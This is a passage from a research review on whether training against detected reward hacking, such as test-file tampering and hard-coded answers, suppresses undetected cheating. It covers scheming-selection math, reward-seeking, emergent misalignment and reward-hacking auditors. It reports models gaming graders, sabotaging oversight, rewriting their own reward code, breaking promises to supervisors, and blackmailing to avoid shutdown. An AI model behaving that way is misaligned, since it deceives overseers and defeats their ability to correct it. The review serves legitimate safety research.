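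It also weakens as training gets longer. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* itself notes work in which prolonged reinforcement learning extended what a model could do, and developers keep scaling up reinforcement learning. The forum post *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* suggests that weak reinforcement learning may mostly amplify characters the model already has, while strong reinforcement learning overrides them. It does not say at what point this change happens.

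Extrapolating from early checkpoints can miss a later reversal. In the toy model, uncaught cheating first falls relative to honest work and then rises, so a straight line fitted to the first 50 steps would wrongly predict that training removes it. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found, across eight models and seven algorithms, that a single dominant direction of parameter change accounted for over 99 per cent of the gains in reasoning and moved roughly linearly during training. Extrapolating from a short early stretch sped training up by as much as 2.5 times and kept more than 96 per cent of the performance. These results concern the ability that the reward targets, and may not carry over to uncaught cheating.

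### Weighing the benefit against the risk

A framework posted on an alignment forum applies selection to whole models instead of single runs. It concerns scheming, in which a model hides misaligned aims from its developers. Training could produce an aligned model, a weak schemer that the detector catches at least some of the time, or a strong schemer that it misses. Their probabilities before training against the detector are $P(A)$, $P(W)$ and $P(S)$.

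Suppose training against the detector rules out every weak schemer and does nothing else. The other two probabilities then grow in proportion, and the chance of a strong schemer becomes

$$\frac{P(S)}{P(A) + P(S)}$$

In one example, a model starts with a 30 per cent chance of being aligned, a 10 per cent chance of being a strong schemer, and a 60 per cent chance of being neither. Training raises the chance that it is aligned to 75 per cent and the chance that it is a strong schemer to 25 per cent. If strong schemers are the main danger, training has made matters worse.

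Training might also generalize, and the framework represents this with a coefficient $R$: the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers after training, divided by the same ratio before. An $R$ above 1 means that training favours aligned models. The chance of a strong schemer stays level or falls only if

$$R \ge 1 + \frac{P(W)}{P(A)}$$

In the example, $R$ has to be at least 3. A value between 1 and 3 improves the ratio but still leaves strong schemers more likely than before, because some of the probability that weak schemers lost goes to strong schemers instead of aligned models.

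The formula implies that more flags warrant more caution. This is counterintuitive, because a model should learn more about what to avoid from more examples of misbehaviour, but under the framework those examples also specify more precisely which failures are detectable. The source of the flags matters too, because $P(W)$ is a probability across models, such as checkpoints trained in roughly the same way. A thousand flags from one bad checkpoint are less worrying than a few flags from each of many checkpoints, because some of those many might become strong schemers under pressure.

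The framework makes strong assumptions. It assumes that models come in three distinct types, that the filter on weak schemers is perfect, and that developers can only choose whether to train on the incriminating examples, with no option of using them to find and fix the cause. It also leaves out other uses for a detector, such as keeping evidence of scheming to persuade others of the risk. Developers would still have to estimate $R$. They could train against some detectors and evaluate with others, but a reader objected that researchers don't currently have enough detectors whose errors are independent.

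A further difficulty is that, in the toy model, $R$ depends on when training stops. When the condition is applied to runs instead of models, $R$ must be at least $1 + 32/60$, or about 1.5, for uncaught cheating not to become more common. With $P = 1$, $R$ peaks at 1.16 at step 69, below this threshold, and falls to 0.25 by step 277. With $P = 10$, it reaches about 6 at the bottom of the dip, well above the threshold, and then declines. Measuring $R$ at only one checkpoint could therefore support either decision.

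### Pleasing the grader as a shared feature

The shared feature discussed so far is present in cheats and absent from honest work. Reinforcement learning may also strengthen a feature common to all three behaviours, which is a tendency to produce whatever the grader will score highly. "Grader" here means the whole automated process that assigns the reward, including any detector.

Apollo Research has verified its framework for measuring training pressures, Trait Selection Decomposition, across several reinforcement learning pipelines. The toy model in *Physics of RL* concerns one possible pressure, the variety of the training tasks. It leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking (reasoning aimed at the reward itself) more likely to emerge. In this model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate, however small its initial probability. The boundary where it starts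 to dominate is close to a straight line when variety and initial probability are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

The inner-product rule suggests that strategies which work in every environment gain from every update, while a trick that works in only one gains only from updates in that environment. Generality alone doesn't explain why training would strengthen reward-seeking in particular, because arithmetic probably generalizes well too, as a reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out.

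Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for reward-seeking in real models. A model that tries to please the grader and one that tries to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers changed what the model believes about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of synthetic documents in which the grader prefers one coding style while another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each authority prefers, never how AI models behave. The difference in behaviour between the two copies shows whose preference the model follows.

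They applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

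The effect also grew during training in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the job only by breaking the promise. An early checkpoint broke it 40 per cent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24 per cent when they said that it rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. All these results come from one training run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. The increase was weaker and less certain in some of the coding evaluations.

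Their test on reward hackers is closer to the case of the coding agent. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had used reinforcement learning to train two models until they passed coding tasks by modifying the test files. On a choice of coding style unrelated to cheating, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 afterwards in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. The training had apparently strengthened something much broader than a habit of modifying tests.

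There is some evidence that this has an internal representation. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, which reports that the model represents more and less hackable environments differently. The card also reports that steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

A large overlap between caught and uncaught cheating is weak evidence for the shared-feature hypothesis unless both overlap less with honest work. In the toy model, a penalty on caught cheats reduces uncaught ones only because honest work lacks the shared feature. If all three behaviours have a feature at equal strength, it cancels out of every score relative to honest work, and weakening or strengthening it doesn't affect the choice between them.

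A tendency to please the grader may respond to penalties in another way. Højmark and colleagues suggest that training against misbehaviour might only update such a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards in particular settings. The effect of a penalty on rewritten tests would then extend to stored answers only as far as the model expects a penalty there too. If it expects one everywhere, both kinds of cheating could fall to zero, which would count as removal by any behavioural measure. But the drop would last only as long as the expectation, and the 9 and 87 per cent figures for the late o3 checkpoint show how much can depend on what a model expects.

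In an Anthropic experiment described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude Opus on the most flawed training environments they could find. The model cheated extensively on graded tasks, including new ones. On alignment tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to comply by telling it that it would be graded and putting a visible grader in its environment. The cheating had spread to situations with a grader, the feature that the training tasks shared.

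It is uncertain how common reward-seeking models will be. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that the misbehaviour of current models, such as hard-coding test cases and downplaying problems, increasingly resembles an effort to score well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several related motivations that training favours about equally, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. One reason is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the scoring is acceptable. A model that follows instructions can then earn the full reward too, so training is less likely to replace it with one that seeks reward for its own sake.

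## Why narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour broadly

Penalising a model for rewriting tests can reduce its use of stored answers only if the two cheats share features, and the experiments described so far do not measure how much they share. The best-studied case of one bad behaviour spreading to others is emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. Researchers have measured how far it spreads, looked for the features responsible, and blocked those features during training.

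### Insecure code and its controls

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 and described it in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. The user never asked for the security holes and the assistant never mentioned them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

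*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that only 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers had selected, and 6 per cent on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

Two control datasets help narrow down the cause. One pairs the same requests with secure code. The other, the educational dataset, keeps the insecure answers but changes the requests so that the user has a legitimate reason to ask for vulnerable code, such as teaching a security course. Neither produced broad misalignment. Since the educational answers contain the same code, exposure to vulnerable code can't be the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues suggested that the context matters because the educational answers make sense without malicious intent.

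The educational control prevented less misalignment than it first appeared to. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with seven fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they added wording that resembled the educational requests to the same questions, 7.1 per cent of answers were misaligned. Copies trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. In GPT-4o, the educational wording produced only 0.3 per cent misaligned answers. So in GPT-4.1, at least, the educational framing confined the misalignment to prompts that resembled the training requests but did not fully prevent it.

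The effect is also far from universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) warns that measured rates depend on the questions, the judge model and the score thresholds, and that a loss of ability can be mistaken for misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that seemingly minor properties of the training data can also change the results considerably. Comparing a model with a control in the same experiment is therefore much more informative than comparing percentages from different studies.

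### Other bad lessons, including reward hacks

Many datasets besides insecure code have this effect. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues generated 6,000 questions in each of several other areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers from any of these areas made it broadly misaligned, more so than insecure code did, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones.

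Reinforcement learning produced the same kind of spread. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded bad answers in four areas, and found significant broad misalignment in many cases. A reward is a single number, so it conveys much less than a written example answer. They infer from this that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because training draws on a representation the model already has. This is encouraging for penalties, which also reach the model as a single number.

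Fine-tuning a model to reward hack can also change its behaviour broadly. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor et al., 2025) reported that training models to reward hack on harmless tasks generalizes to misaligned behaviour. Wang and colleagues found a milder effect in models trained to cheat on real coding problems. These models became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but scored zero for misalignment on the main test.

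For the coding agent, whether one kind of cheating leads to another matters more than whether cheating leads to praise for dictators. *Countdown-Code* comes close to testing this. It fine-tuned models on about 15,600 model-written solutions to arithmetic puzzles, 1.2 per cent of which were cheats. Reinforcement learning then raised the cheating rate of Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, to 96 per cent, and nearly all of its cheats rewrote the test file. Without the fine-tuning, the same reinforcement learning left the model honest.

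The researchers then gave their trained models ordinary programming problems with some of the tests visible. The models cheated there too, though cheating now meant copying values from the visible tests or returning hard-coded answers. Rewarding models for tampering with a puzzle's files therefore seems to have encouraged something very like stored answers elsewhere. These are the two cheats in the running example, and the result suggests that they share something inside the model. However, the experiment rewarded cheating instead of penalizing it, and some models were less affected. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, hardly cheated even after the same fine-tuning.

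### Persona features

Wang and colleagues also looked for what the narrow and the broad misbehaviour have in common. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, in this case 2.1 million. They compared each feature's average activity on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen. They then steered the model with each one by adding it to the activations or subtracting it.

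Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Many of the others relate to sarcasm or satire, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

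Wang and colleagues explain this with something close to the toy model's shared feature. In pretraining, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character. Fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, because this makes the training answers more probable. The same character would recommend robbing a bank to someone who needs money, so that answer becomes more probable too.

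The feature is more sensitive than the behavioural test. Its activity rose when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score became positive at 25 per cent bad data for health advice and at 75 per cent for code. The feature was also more active in the reward-hacking model that scored zero on the main test. A shared feature can thus become more active well before its effects appear in sampled answers.

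But one feature doesn't account for the whole effect. Models trained on insecure code tended to violate privacy or mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice tended to give users more bad advice. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced illegal recommendations but no extra factual errors, though steering with other features could produce such errors.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated this analysis in four open models. It compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers in the same area, which largely cancelled out changes due to the subject matter. Fine-tuning on bad answers gave misalignment rates of 17 to 35 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, steering a single feature that is active on requests to adopt an "evil" or "uncensored" mode gave a rate of 62 per cent.

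Only about a fifth of the features that looked relevant could induce misalignment, and removing the ones that induced it most strongly did not always reverse it. In Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, subtracting the top feature failed to restore alignment across all the training areas. A feature that can produce a behaviour may not be the one that produces it in a given trained model, so steering alone is not a reliable way to identify the feature that two cheats share.

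Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web pages for texts that activate these features, and found stories about villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning on these human-written texts did not reliably cause coherent misalignment, even after the researchers reformatted them as answers to questions. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material caused misalignment at rates of up to 10 per cent in Gemma 3. Pairs written from random web pages led to a rate of 4 per cent under the same settings. So the content of the examples matters, but so does either their form or some property of model-written text.

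### One shared direction or several

If different bad lessons strengthen the same feature, that feature should appear in separately trained models. Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for it in 2025 with a simpler method than the sparse autoencoder. For each misaligned model, they subtracted its average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones, which gives a direction in activation space. The directions from models trained on different datasets were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, and intervening along one model's direction could suppress misalignment in another.

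In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) extended the comparison to attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, and ranked 368 heads in each copy by how much they contributed to the misaligned direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. Replacing the output of each copy's top five heads with that of the original model cut misalignment from 39 to 23 per cent for medicine, from 51 to 13 for finance and from 42 to 11 for sports. Replacing random sets of heads reduced it much less. The replacement test used only nine prompts, so the exact sizes of these reductions are uncertain.

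*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) provides further evidence. Researchers identified weights associated with misalignment in one narrow area and removed them before fine-tuning the model on a different area. This often reduced the broad misalignment that the fine-tuning would otherwise have caused.

The agreement may depend on how similar the datasets are. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, point out that the medical, financial and sports datasets all involve people asking for advice. In the open model Olmo, they found a cosine similarity of 0.77 between the medical and financial directions, but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code directions. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent. Removing the insecure-code model's direction from it instead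 raised its misalignment to 15.3 per cent.

Converting a dataset from advice to code, or from code to advice, roughly halved its effect even though the content stayed the same. Li and colleagues also measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the training data in the original model's activation space. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, using the best-predicting layer for each. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no such consistent pattern. A feature whose influence fades with distance from the training examples would therefore explain the spread better than a general evil persona would.

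This matters for the coding agent because rewritten tests and stored answers arise in the same kind of task. They may be more similar to each other than bad medical advice is to insecure code. But they could differ in a way the model represents clearly, such as whether a run edits a file.

### Why the general lesson is easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and remain well-behaved otherwise. This would meet the training objective just as well as misbehaving in general. Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in a 2026 paper, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, that this narrow solution exists but is harder to learn than the general one.

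This conclusion is based on two measures, efficiency and stability, and the general solution did better on both. Efficiency is how low a training loss (the error that training reduces) a solution reaches for a given size of parameter change. Stability is how well the solution keeps its low loss when the parameters are slightly disturbed.

In the toy model, increasing the weight on a feature by one unit raises the score by the feature's strength, so strong features are more efficient, giving the same benefit for a smaller change in weight. A general feature for bad advice may already be strong. A narrow solution needs something that represents bad advice only when the subject is medicine, which may be weaker or may have to combine several features. Training also doesn't penalise the general solution, because the data contains no good answers on other subjects.

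Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) looked for narrow solutions by varying the learning-rate schedule when fine-tuning a Qwen model on risky financial advice. None of the schedules produced a clearly better-aligned model at a similar or lower training loss. In most runs, broad misalignment increased as the training loss fell. These results fit the argument, but the test is limited because changing the schedule adds no training pressure towards a narrow solution.

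Schreiber and Goldstein's results complicate the argument. In their runs, broad misalignment emerged only after the model had nearly mastered the narrow task. In medical fine-tuning, stopping early avoided a broader loss of truthfulness in 67 per cent of cases. If the general solution were easier at every stage, one would expect it to appear first. One possible explanation is that the model's probabilities shift before its sampled answers become bad enough for a judge to count them. Detecting that shift would require a more sensitive measure.

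### A subspace found before fine-tuning

Nadaf provides such a measure and tests directly whether the shared structure exists before the narrow fine-tuning. Most earlier work extracted its directions from models that were already misaligned, so the fine-tuning could have created them. Nadaf extracted them from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct without any such fine-tuning.

The method has the model read the same answer twice, once with instructions that describe the speaker as dangerously reckless and once as cautious. Because the answer is identical, the difference in activations reflects how the model represents the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four areas, including code, and kept the four main directions of difference in each. These directions span a small subspace of the 5,120-dimensional activation space.

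The four subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 657 times the overlap expected of random subspaces. About 82 per cent of their shared structure lay outside a comparable structure for writing style. Code shared this structure almost as fully as the advice topics did. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found nearly unrelated medical and code directions, but they measured them after fine-tuning. The original model can contain a common structure even if fine-tuning on different datasets uses it to different degrees.

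#### The first training step

Nadaf next asked whether the first step of fine-tuning already pushes towards broad misalignment. The measure is a margin $\mathcal{M}$, the log-probability of misaligned answers minus that of aligned answers to unrelated questions. If $L$ is the loss on the training data, the predicted effect of the first step on the margin is

$$R = \nabla \mathcal{M} \cdot u, \qquad u = -\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L)$$

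This is the inner-product rule adapted to Adam's first step. A positive $R$ means the step makes misaligned answers more likely relative to aligned ones.

The first step on insecure code had a larger $R$ than the first step on the same code with an educational framing in 69 per cent of 75 groups of prompts. But the difference was only about 7 per cent of the effect the two datasets shared, and a step on ordinary friendly chat was even better aligned with the margin than a step on insecure code. Most of the first step's effect on the margin is therefore unrelated to bad intent.

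The measure forecasts later training fairly well. Nadaf compared $R$ for each group of prompts with how the margin actually moved at six checkpoints, up to step 375. The correlations were between 0.77 and 0.80, and the slope was essentially the same at step 20 as at the end. However, the measure mainly predicts which prompts are easy to move under any fine-tuning. The margin also rose on average after training on the educational code.

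Judging the model's answers for misalignment did not confirm the difference between the two datasets. After training on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on educational code, which is the reverse of the original finding. The evidence that intent matters at the first step is therefore a small effect on probabilities that does not appear in this model's behaviour.

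#### Blocking and adding the subspace

The strongest evidence comes from interventions. In one experiment, Nadaf removed the subspace from the model's activations on every pass during fine-tuning, so that the model could not use it. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7 to 0.0 per cent. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5 per cent.

The opposite experiment added the subspace to the activations of the original model, which had received no bad training. As the strength increased, the misalignment rate rose from zero to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and finally 45.4 per cent, while at least 98 per cent of the answers remained coherent. A random vector of the same size had no such effect. Together these experiments are good evidence that a structure already in the model can produce broad misalignment, and that the misalignment caused by this fine-tuning depended on that structure.

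These results do not show that removal affects only the bad behaviour. The model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The removal may have eliminated a specific disposition to misbehave, or it may have prevented the model from portraying any bad character. Nadaf did not run the test that would distinguish these explanations. The narrow score also uses the same alignment ratings as the broad score, so the two falls are not independent evidence.

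If the loss is real, it suggests that bad advice depends mostly on the shared structure, which corresponds to a high overlap in the toy model. A model with an adequate private route to the narrow behaviour could have learned it without the shared subspace.

#### Changing the model afterwards

The timing of the intervention made a large difference. When Nadaf removed the subspace only while an already misaligned model was answering, misalignment fell by about a third. The remaining misalignment may depend on other features, or removing the subspace this way may be less effective.

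Nadaf tried three edits to the trained weights, and none worked. The first was meant to separate a general disposition to misbehave from the ability to depict a bad author, but Nadaf found no clear separation. The second subtracted the persona component from the weight change from fine-tuning, but the component was only 0.3 per cent of that change, and subtracting it did not reduce broad misalignment. The third changed the weights that write into the subspace. Afterwards, adding the misaligned directions still brought the behaviour back at the same strength as before, and about 97 per cent of the extracted structure remained inside the subspace the edit was meant to clear.

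All three edits used the same method to translate activation directions into weight directions, and the results hardly overlapped with the weight directions that fine-tuning changes. A better edit could therefore still work. Blocking the subspace in the weight updates during training also barely changed misalignment, which was 26.6 per cent with the block and 26.7 per cent without it. A direction that matters in the activations may not show where training stores the behaviour.

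Nadaf's study uses one model at one size and one fine-tuning method. The model had already been instruction-tuned, so the study does not establish whether pretraining or later training created the subspace.

### Persona-model collapse

Fine-tuning might also make a model misbehave by damaging its ability to keep characters distinct. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, call this persona-model collapse. They had four models answer 30 questions about moral values while playing each of 100 characters, and repeated every question ten times.

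Models trained on insecure code gave more extreme answers. In GPT-4o, the share of ratings at either end of the scale rose from 19 per cent before fine-tuning to 73 per cent afterwards, compared with 48 per cent after training on secure code. Answers to the same question in the same role also became less stable. A measure of stability fell by 75 per cent on average with insecure code and by 60 per cent with secure code, so much of the instability comes from fine-tuning in general.

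Costa and Vicente checked that GPT-4o could still follow the response format, and all its variants got every answer right on a simple lookup task. They also measured how many dimensions the representations of 1,000 characters effectively occupied in a large Qwen model. In the final layer, this number fell by 10.5 per cent after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. Averaged over all layers, the difference was only about half a percentage point.

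This evidence makes some collapse plausible but doesn't show that it causes the misalignment. Costa and Vicente themselves say that collapse can coexist with a shift towards a darker persona. The steering results of Wang, Vetter and Nadaf are stronger causal evidence for persona features, because changing the features changed the behaviour.

If two kinds of cheating share a strengthened feature, penalising one can weaken that feature. But if cheating spreads because the model no longer distinguishes clearly between acceptable and unacceptable roles, penalising one kind may make it less likely without restoring that distinction.

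### From bad examples to penalized cases

Under the inner-product rule, a small penalty has about the opposite effect of a small reward. Evidence that narrow misbehaviour depends on general features therefore gives some reason to expect a penalty's effects to spread to other behaviours, at least in the first steps of training.

The fine-tuning studies train on bad examples without a detector that flags some and misses others, or an opposing reward for the ones it misses. Even if we knew exactly how broadly such training changes behaviour, we could not predict the outcome of training with a detector without also knowing its catch rate and the rewards.

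The missing reward also changes which solution is easiest to learn. When every training example is bad, training doesn't penalise being bad in general. Dubiński and colleagues mixed poisonous fish recipes with harmless recipes for other dishes. When 20 per cent of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions, but it gave some when the questions mentioned fishing or the sea. For example, 8.7 per cent of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The harmless recipes had apparently taught the model where the bad behaviour applied.

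A detector that misses some kinds of cheating creates a similar contrast. Rewarding honest solutions gives the coding agent no reason to distinguish between kinds of cheating, since an agent that had given up all of them could produce the same solutions. Rewarding a run that uses stored answers does give it a reason, because training then penalises only cheating that changes the test file. The narrow lesson, "leave the test file alone", is also very simple. The finding that general solutions are easier to learn may therefore not hold when the signature is easy to separate from the misbehaviour.

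Blocking a feature also has a different effect from penalizing its activity. Nadaf removed the subspace, so the model could not use it at all, while a model trained with a penalty can find another way to lower it. Nadaf cites two published attempts to use a penalty. In one, the model learned to represent the unwanted trait along other directions, and in the other, the misalignment returned during a second pass through the data.

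A penalty also has to weaken a behaviour the agent already shows, whereas most of these experiments create a new one. Wang and colleagues reversed emergent misalignment with a few hundred good examples, but unlike a penalty on a flagged run, those examples demonstrate what to do instead.

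## Whether corrections spread as widely as bad lessons

### Reversing emergent misalignment

The best evidence that corrections spread comes from the OpenAI study that traced emergent misalignment to persona features. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned. They then fine-tuned one copy of this model on secure code and another on correct health advice. After 35 training steps of four examples each, 0.1 per cent of the first copy's answers on the main test were misaligned (a single ambiguous answer), compared with 0.5 per cent of the second copy's. About 140 good examples had therefore undone most of the visible effect of 6,000 bad ones, even when the good examples were about an unrelated subject.

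The subject of the good data did matter for the original bad habit. After this second round of training, the copy trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the copy trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data from another area mainly suppresses the broad misalignment, while good data from the same area also reverses the narrow lesson. In terms of the toy model, health advice can weaken a feature that insecure code shares with bad advice in general, but it barely changes the features specific to insecure code. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some kinds had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

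Vetter and colleagues suggest a possible reason why so little data was enough. In their open models, fine-tuning on bad answers strengthened misaligned persona features and suppressed features related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant. A suppressed feature is still in the model, so a correction may only have to reactivate it, which should take much less training than building it did.

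Some of the apparent speed may be an artefact, though. *An Emergent Mirage* describes training a Qwen model in alternating phases on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, which then stayed aligned through a second phase of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. A similar difference might have contributed to Wang and colleagues' health result, since health advice differs from insecure code in length and style as well as quality.

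### Safety training that stops short of agentic tasks

An earlier study found a correction that spread only partly. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks whose scoring could be gamed in increasingly serious ways, beginning with flattering the user's opinions. Models that had gone through the whole series occasionally rewrote the code that computed their own reward, although no task had trained them to do so. Retraining them not to game the early tasks made this rarer but did not eliminate it. Adding harmlessness training to the series did not prevent it either.

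MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a much clearer limit to how far corrections spread in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They let a model learn to reward hack in coding environments that Anthropic used for real training, and it became broadly misaligned and even attempted sabotage when working as a coding agent. They then trained it on ordinary chat prompts using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from a model of human preferences. The misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests but persisted on agentic tests, where the model uses tools over many steps. Dubiński and colleagues report that up to 70 per cent of the earlier misalignment remained on some agentic tests.

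Anthropic had found the same limit in a released model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all harmlessness training at the time consisted of chats without tools. The researchers kept the users' requests in these training environments but made the system prompts more varied and added descriptions of tools that were of no use for the requests. This substantially reduced misalignment on the agentic tests. Since the content of the correction had not changed, superficial features of the training, such as the absence of tools, had apparently helped confine it to chat.

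In one of two further experiments with insecure code, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Afterwards the model gave misaligned answers to about 0.1 per cent of standard questions, and to 0.41 per cent when the prompt also asked it to write its answer as a Python string. In the original study of emergent misalignment, cues that evoked coding had raised the rate from 20 to 65 per cent. The 10,000 conversations had therefore removed nearly all of the misalignment, both with and without the Python request.

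In the other experiment, they mixed the insecure code and the good conversations in one training set. Good conversations protected ordinary chat even when they made up only 10 per cent of the set, with GPT-4o giving misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of standard questions. With the Python instruction, however, 25.0 per cent of its answers were misaligned, and raising the share of good conversations to 80 per cent lowered this only to 22.3 per cent.

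Good data thus improved behaviour in the coding context when it came after the insecure code, but had little effect there when the two were mixed. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different amounts of data. One likely reason for the difference is that the insecure code in the mixed set kept reinforcing bad behaviour in the coding context while the conversations discouraged it elsewhere. Training against a detector is more like the mixed set, since the same run penalises caught cheats and rewards uncaught ones.

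### A transfer table for reward hacking

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, measured how well a defence built for one kind of reward hacking works on others. They studied sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy), padding answers to make them longer, and gaming the tests in programming tasks. Their detector, the auditor, is a small network that reads the internal activations of the reward model and estimates the probability $A$ that a high-scoring answer is genuine. During training, the policy receives

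$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where $R$ is the ordinary reward and $\gamma$ sets how severely the auditor's doubts reduce it. Beigi and colleagues trained auditors on one kind of hacking and measured all three:

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Answer length | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor | 72.4% | 347 tokens | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 tokens | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 tokens | 51.6% |
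| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 tokens | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 tokens | 21.4% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model was sycophantic in 36.2 per cent of cases, wrote 148 tokens on average and gamed 4.2 per cent of the programming tasks. Relative to these baselines, the sycophancy auditor prevented about 85 per cent of the growth in length but only 23 per cent of the growth in code gaming.

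Detection transferred in the same pattern. Beigi and colleagues measured it by the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploit (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.75 to 0.77 for transfer between sycophancy and length in either direction, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when one of the two domains was code gaming.

We would expect this match if the defence worked mainly by detection. The auditor trained on sycophancy also scores answers in the new domain and lowers their reward whenever it recognizes an exploit. The table therefore mostly shows how well the detector generalizes, and the spread of updates may have contributed little. To isolate that spread, a researcher would have to use the auditor only while training on sycophancy, then count code gaming in the resulting model without auditing any code.

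Even the weaker transfer in the table may overstate what the auditor does. The auditor trained on code gaming could barely recognize exploits in the other domains, yet it prevented about half of the growth in both sycophancy and length. Beigi and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on an apparently identical starting model with a KL penalty and no auditor. This gave 57.6 per cent sycophancy, 271 tokens and 47.9 per cent code gaming, very close to the results for auditors trained on code and used in the other two domains, or the reverse. Multiplying rewards by a number below one makes them smaller relative to the KL term, so a poor auditor could reduce hacking just by keeping the model nearer to its starting point.

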